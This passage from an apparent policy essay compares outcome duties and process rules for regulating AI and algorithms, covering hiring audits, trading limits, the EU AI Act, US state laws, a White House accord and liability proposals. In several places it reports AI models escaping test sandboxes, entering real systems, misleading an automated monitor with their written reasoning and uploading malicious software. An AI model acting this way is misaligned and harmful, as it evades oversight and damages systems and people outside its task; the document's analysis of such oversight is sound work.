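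Many process rules require a firm to examine its own system and record what it finds, rather than barring an input or setting a limit. Gillis and colleagues call these "evaluation obligations", as opposed to "mandates", which restrict the system itself. The old European compromise on insurance imposed a similar duty, since insurers could keep setting prices by sex as long as they published their statistics.

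New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is one of the few process rules for algorithms with a record to examine. It applies to software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use the software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.6 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply.

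Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers software only if it largely replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with a bad ratio has a clear reason to decide that it does not. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies.

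Nobody has shown that the law changed who gets hired. It would be hard to find out, because so few audits have been published and there are no figures from before the law.

Audits can work better when auditors don't depend on the companies they audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally a plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For some plants, picked at random, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid the fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

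Auditors in the experiment had a legal limit to check against, which New York lacks. A regulator would learn more from an honest audit of a pricing model than from a dishonest one, but the audit might not lower anybody's price if no rule attached a consequence to the result. Letting the regulator assign the auditor is still an inexpensive improvement, and it would work for an insurer's model as well as for a factory.

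Required planning can also reduce harm, even without a limit on the harm itself. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared American factories in states that required pollution-prevention plans with factories in other states. Releases of toxic chemicals fell by roughly 30 per cent more in the states that required plans, though the benefit seems to have faded after some years. The factories already had to report their releases publicly, so managers and neighbours could see whether a plan was working, but there is no comparable public register for fair value.

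### Limits that remove an option

Process rules work best when waiting for results would be a mistake. Suppose a trading system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a failure that would bankrupt its owner. A regulator that looked only at results would have a 99% chance of seeing no such failure in ten years. A regulator enforcing a process rule could check on any day whether the system has a working limit on its orders, without measuring the harm or proving who caused it. Shavell's analysis also supports such rules here, because a bankrupt firm cannot pay for the damage.

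In late July 2012 the American broker Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still ran old code, which on 1 August sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost Knight more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

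Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to block orders above set sizes and prices before they reach the market. They must also have a kill switch that cancels all their outstanding orders at once. A case from May 2022 shows why the blocks need to be absolute. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls stopped $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. The trader was able to dismiss an on-screen warning without reading all of it, and no control rejected the whole order. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million.

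Neither accident involved a system that had learned its own strategy, but an order limit works the same way regardless of who or what produced the order. It has an advantage over barring an input, because a model deprived of one fact can use others, while every order must pass the same check before it reaches the market. The limit has to cover the total as well as each order, or a system can split a large order into many small ones. It also has to run in separate software that the trading system cannot alter, given how often the language models in Anthropic's tests tried to leave their sandbox.

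Order limits do not stop a system that manipulates prices with small orders, or learns to keep prices high alongside its competitors, because it never reaches the limit. A kill switch can also be costly to use, since it may leave a firm holding shares it was about to sell.

An insurer could put a similar gate between its pricing model and its customers, using a program that blocks any quote above a set multiple of the driver's expected claims. Even if the model found a new way to recognize inattentive customers every week, it could not charge them more than the limit. It could still charge all of them exactly the limit, though. The gate would also have to count instalment interest and add-ons in the price, or the model could move the overcharge there.

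## How do current AI laws and proposals combine outcomes and process?

Few AI laws contain a hard limit like a cap on an insurer's quotes. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, found that almost every government then acting on AI had chosen management-based regulation, which leaves firms to plan for their own risks. Most laws and agreements since then take the same approach. Several also include a duty about results, but usually in such general terms that someone else has to decide how to measure them.

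### Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and puts most of its other requirements on the providers of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Pricing for life and health insurance also counts as high-risk, but pricing for car insurance does not. A health insurer would therefore have to follow rules that don't apply to the car insurer in the earlier examples. The health insurer would also have to assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

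*Article 9* of the EU AI Act requires a provider to identify its system's known and reasonably foreseeable risks and take steps to reduce them. It also adds a duty about the result, that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The provider makes this judgement first, and the article sets no numerical limit. If a health insurer found that its model overcharged one customer in 50, Article 9 would not settle whether that was acceptable. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links the Act to the safety-regulation principle that firms should make risks as low as reasonably practicable. Under that principle, the insurer would have to keep working on the problem until further improvement cost far more than it was worth.

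Providers must also write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and contains at least the items on a set list. Detailed technical standards are meant to make compliance easier. The Act presumes that a system meets a requirement if it conforms to the official standard for it, so a company can meet a general duty by following a list of steps.

According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers manage quality.

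The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The stated reasons were that standards and guidance were late and that some countries were slow to set up authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only gained time.

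The EU could have let the general duties apply without the standards, much as the FCA did when it declined to illustrate fair value for insurers, but it decided that this would cost companies too much. Relying on detailed standards therefore means that any delay in the standards also delays the broad duty.

A provider that puts a system on the market before the new dates can keep selling that type and model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. The regulation's explanation of this exemption does not mention retraining, so a provider could argue that a model with new parameters, and perhaps a new pricing strategy, still has the old design.

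The other change lets more firms process sensitive personal data, within strict limits, to detect and correct bias. A car insurer would not have to look for the proxy discrimination described earlier, but it could use data on customers' ethnic origin to do so if no other data would work.

### A ban that covers unintended results

The same regulation added a ban that fits learned systems better than most of the Act. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not supply AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. An image generator may be able to produce such images even though nobody designed it to, so the drafters had to decide when its provider is responsible.

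A provider breaks the law if producing the material is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the law if two other conditions hold together:

1. The system's design, training or capabilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

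The regulation lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data or filtering the output, but leaves the choice to the provider. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

This avoids a problem that the ban on defeat devices would have with a trained engine controller, because a regulator can establish a breach without finding a switch or proving a purpose. The regulator can test the system by requesting the forbidden pictures and measuring how often it produces them. A provider also has to respond when users find a way around a safeguard, even if the safeguard worked at release.

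Lawmakers could write a similar rule for pricing systems that foreseeably overcharge inattentive customers. It would be harder to enforce than a ban on certain images, because an investigator can recognize a banned image by looking at it but would have to argue that a price of £450 is an overcharge.

### California and Colorado

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by its result, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

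However, the law sets no maximum level of that risk. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the framework. A developer with a vague framework therefore has fewer commitments it can break. Publication should discourage vagueness somewhat, since customers and journalists can compare frameworks.

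Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident require that somebody was hurt or that a catastrophic risk came about, though one covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. Claude Mythos 5's entry into a security company's database would probably not have qualified. Leaving out most near misses is a weakness in a law meant to help the state learn about poorly understood risks, because near misses are far more common than catastrophes.

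A law Colorado passed in 2024 came closer to an outcome duty. The original text required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as lending and hiring, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company that followed listed steps, including a risk-management programme and regular impact assessments, was presumed to have taken reasonable care, but the attorney general could rebut the presumption with other evidence.

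This is a sensible way to combine outcome-based duties with process rules. Following the steps gives a company some certainty, but does not protect it completely if its managers knew the system was treating people unfairly. The approach could not be tested on schedule because in August 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed a two-page voluntary accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It describes four layers of control for frontier models. In December the companies agreed on dates for these layers, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

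| Layer | What it is for | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
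| Board committee | Oversee the other three layers | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Nearly all of this is management-based. The exception is an outcome-based promise that models will not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. It followed incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in which models did so. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the December version, under which the companies will "monitor the alignment of models" to prevent such behavior.

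The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets the companies decide how far their own oversight goes. Stan adds that the accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The companies will also hire their own auditors, an arrangement that let polluting factories in Gujarat get false reports until researchers changed it.

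The accord could still become the basis for stronger rules. Its text allows that governments might eventually turn the measures into law, and Congress already has proposals to draw on. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that appeared in June 2026 alongside OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework.

The table below sorts the main provisions of these laws and agreements the same way as the opening table of ends and means.

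| | Ends: what must result | Means: how the firm does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | EU ban on systems that foreseeably make intimate images without consent | EU list of technical documentation; California's deadlines for reporting incidents; Colorado's impact assessments (2024 text) |
| General | EU duty to leave only "acceptable" risk; Colorado's duty of reasonable care (2024 text); the accord's promise about entering other systems | EU risk management; California's published frameworks; the accord's internal teams, auditors and board committees |

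None of these provisions sets a numerical limit with an official test, as an emissions standard does. Even the image ban depends on words such as "reasonable" and "adequate". Lawmakers may be wise to avoid such limits, given how engine makers gamed their test. But without an accepted measure of danger, a regulator can see that a company has followed its risk plan and still not know whether its models are safe.

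### The SEC's attempt to regulate the objective

All these measures let the company choose its system's objective. In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a duty that would have restricted that choice. It would have covered stockbrokers and investment advisers that use technology to predict or influence investors' behaviour, such as an app that chooses which funds to show someone.

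Under the SEC's proposal, a conflict of interest existed whenever the technology took the firm's interest into account. If this put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's, the firm had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect. Telling investors about the conflict was not enough, because the SEC doubted that disclosure could work when a system learns from each person's behaviour and acts on huge numbers of people at once.

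Suppose an app can recommend one of two funds. The first is worth $50 to the investor and earns the firm $5, while the second is worth $40 to the investor and earns the firm $20. An app trained to maximize the sum picks the second fund, because its total is $60 and the first fund's is $55. The firm could eliminate the conflict by removing its own revenue from the objective, and the app would then recommend the first fund.

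It might instead try to neutralize the conflict by giving its revenue a smaller weight, w. The app recommends the first fund if

50 + 5w > 40 + 20w,

which is true when w is below 2/3. That weight may fail for other funds. If the better fund is worth only $1 more to the investor and the worse one earns the firm $15 more, w has to be below 1/15. An app that compares thousands of funds will probably find some pair for which even a tiny weight changes the recommendation.

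Removing revenue from the objective might not be enough either. An app that maximizes the number of trades has no revenue term in its objective, but the firm may earn money on every trade. The proposal therefore included process rules that would have required firms to test their technology for conflicts before using it and periodically afterward, and to keep records of what they found.

Industry groups objected that the proposal defined the technology so broadly that it could include ordinary spreadsheets. They also argued that brokers and advisers already had to act in their clients' best interests, and that the cost would drive firms away from useful tools. Hester Peirce, one of two commissioners who voted against the proposal, criticized it for giving up on disclosure, the usual American remedy for conflicts of interest.

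The objection to the definition was strong, but a narrower definition could have answered it. The argument about existing duties was weaker, because the best-interest rule for brokers covers recommendations, and an app can push people to trade without recommending a particular trade. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, before any firm had to follow it, so nobody knows whether firms could have found the conflicts in their own models.

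This idea would be hard to apply to the car insurer. An adviser is supposed to work for the client, so the law can reasonably require the adviser to leave its own profit out of the calculation. Sellers normally want a higher price, and a pricing model whose objective left out profit would give the insurance away. For sellers, a regulator could at most limit what the objective rewards, for instance by forbidding extra reward for profit from customers who never compare quotes.

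### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes regulating frontier AI in stages. Governments would first require developers to follow broad principles, such as that systems should be safe and secure, though they could write some requirements as specific rules from the start. Regulators and outside reviewers would closely monitor how developers complied, and governments would urgently build up regulators' skills. As people learned which practices worked, the law would probably become more specific, and it might eventually require developers to test for dangerous capabilities according to a set protocol.

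The sequence makes the law more specific, but it also tends to shift the law from requiring a result, such as safety, to requiring a method, such as a testing protocol. If models learn to recognize the protocol, as Volkswagen's cars recognized emissions tests, the later rules could be weaker than the original principle. The principle should therefore stay in force alongside the rules, as the FSA's Principles did in the payment protection insurance case.

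Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven assumptions:

- The risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
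- Developers can cope with uncertain rules.

If these are wrong, they accept that relying more on rules might be better.

Events in 2025 and 2026 support the first two. Models at several leading companies broke out of tests and into real systems, and Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation of why its models did so. Safety practices are so new that six leading AI companies have given themselves until January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their controls.

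But the same incidents weaken the case for starting with principles. Anthropic's models reached the internet because an outside company had misconfigured an exercise. A rule requiring someone to confirm before each test that the internet connection is off would have been easy to write in 2024, and would probably have prevented those four incidents. People can know a good precaution against a model's behavior without knowing much about why the model behaves that way.

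Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 fits both assumptions about developers, that they know most about safety and that they don't always have enough reason to act on it. The company devised exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, which a regulator could hardly have designed, but released the model without them, largely because its staff found that version more usable.

The assumption that regulators lack information is less true than it was. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government their models up to 30 days before release. Britain's AI Security Institute already runs its own tests on frontier models. Thirty days is enough to run many tests, but perhaps not to understand a surprising result and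 get the developer to fix it.

It is harder to judge whether regulators assess practices better than they write rules. Europe's late standards show that writing detailed rules is slow, even for specialists. But New York City's agency also assessed practices poorly, missing most of the possible problems that state auditors found under the hiring law. A regulator without enough skilled staff may be unable to do either task well, so the advice to build capacity is the most urgent part of the proposal.

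The last assumption holds better for big companies than for small ones. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading AI companies met officials at the White House in August to end confusion about the rules. The government kept the resulting framework private, and smaller labs were unhappy. A large company can ask officials what they want, while a small one may have only the published text, so vague principles could favour the companies that most need supervision.

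### Private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose "regulatory markets," in which governments set the required results and leave the methods to licensed private regulators. Hadfield is a legal scholar who was also working with OpenAI at the time, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Their proposal is meant to solve two problems: governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, and industry bodies that have it do not answer to voters when they trade safety against other goals.

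The government would first choose a result, which could be a number, such as how often a bank's system approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. Private companies would then apply for licences to regulate by showing that their methods achieve that result. Every bank or carmaker would have to buy the services of one of these private regulators. A private regulator for banks might build its own AI tools and require its clients to let these tools sample transactions automatically. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better tools than governments would build. A private regulator could hold licences in many countries.

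Firms could shop for the most lenient regulator, as New Zealand's developers could when they chose who certified their buildings. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark would have the government license the private regulators, set rules for competition between them and hold them accountable for the result. This works only if the government can measure the result independently. If it counts only the fraud that private regulators detect, the one that is worst at detecting fraud will have the best record, and regulators as well as firms will gain from the flawed measure.

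### Leashes instead of guardrails

In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum defend management-based regulation. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed barriers, which would also block useful discoveries. Under their approach, a firm would be free to develop new uses of AI as long as it kept studying the risks and stayed ready to intervene, much as a leash lets a dog explore but keeps it near a responsible person. They stress that this protects people only if someone keeps overseeing the AI.

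This describes well what most AI laws now attempt, and American factories that were required to plan for pollution did reduce it for some years. The comparison to a dog on a leash is weakest where a system acts faster than its owner can follow. An insurer's staff cannot review a million quotes the way an owner watches a dog, and a model's written reasoning can mislead an automated monitor, as Mythos 5's did. For such systems, the best control may be a separate program that blocks certain actions, which is close to what Coglianese and Crum call a guardrail.

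### Liability without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, address the problem that much of the law depends on what somebody meant to do. They propose judging AI by objective standards instead. A court could ask whether an AI system's behaviour was reasonable, or treat the system as if it intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies that build and use the system would bear the responsibility, and a company would owe its customers no less care after replacing an employee with software.

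In the pricing example, a court could compare the insurer's conduct with that of a careful firm, which would have tested whether inattentive customers were being charged £100 more. The court would not need to establish that anyone at the insurer wanted this, which removes an obstacle that also arose with defeat devices and tax avoidance. It would still have to decide what is reasonable for a system with no close human equivalent. A human manager would not be careless for failing to examine 100,000 possible quotes, but an insurer whose model can produce them overnight might be careless if it didn't examine them.

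Strict liability makes the firm pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution, so a court does not have to judge its methods. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would apply it to certain harms from advanced AI. To address the judgment-proof problem, he would also let courts impose extra damages after smaller accidents caused by the kind of failure that could also lead to a disaster.

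For illustration, suppose a system has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that costs £10 million, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of one that costs £100 billion. The expected annual harm is £100,000 from small accidents and £1 million from large ones, or £1.1 million in total. If the developer can pay at most £1 billion, it expects to pay only £10,000 a year for large accidents, and £110,000 overall. Ordinary strict liability therefore gives it a tenth of the right incentive to prevent harm.

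A court could make up the missing £990,000 by adding £99 million to the damages for each small accident, which happens once in 100 years on average. The developer would then expect to pay the full £1.1 million. But the court has to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and the method fails if no smaller accident comes before the disaster. The developer could also avoid the added damages by preventing only the small accidents, unless the same precautions prevent both. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which would help pay damages they can't afford but not losses that no insurer could cover.

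Europe has adopted a more limited version. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a revised directive that makes producers strictly liable for defective products, including software. Victims generally still have to prove that the product was defective. They can claim for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for being overcharged.

### Who measures, and what happens when the measure fails

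These five proposals differ most in what happens after a system finds a way to score well without doing what people wanted.

| Proposal | Who measures the result | If the system games the measure | If nobody can undo the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles first | Regulators and outside reviewers | The regulator can enforce the principle and later write a rule | Close oversight could stop a release, if the regulator has that power |
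| Regulatory markets | Private regulators, with the government checking them | The government can change the measure or withdraw a licence | Depends on whether private regulators check systems before use |
| Leashes | Mainly the firm | The firm must revise its plan, or the regulator can object to it | Works if staff or software can intervene in time |
| Objective standards | A court | The court can look at the conduct as a whole | The court can only award money or forbid a repeat |
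| Strict liability | A court, from the harm victims can prove | Gaming a test is no defence, but hiding the harm still pays | Damages deter only up to what the firm or its insurer can pay |

Courts are the hardest to game but the slowest to act. The other three proposals allow earlier action, but the checker needs some indicator of success, which a model may learn to satisfy.

The choice between outcome-based duties and process rules should depend heavily on whether people can undo the harm. An insurer can refund an overcharge with interest, so a regulator can let it experiment and correct the mistakes. But once 15 systems had installed the malicious software that Mythos 5 uploaded, nobody could take it back. For actions like that, a government needs somebody with the power to refuse permission beforehand, and the White House accord gives no outsider that power.
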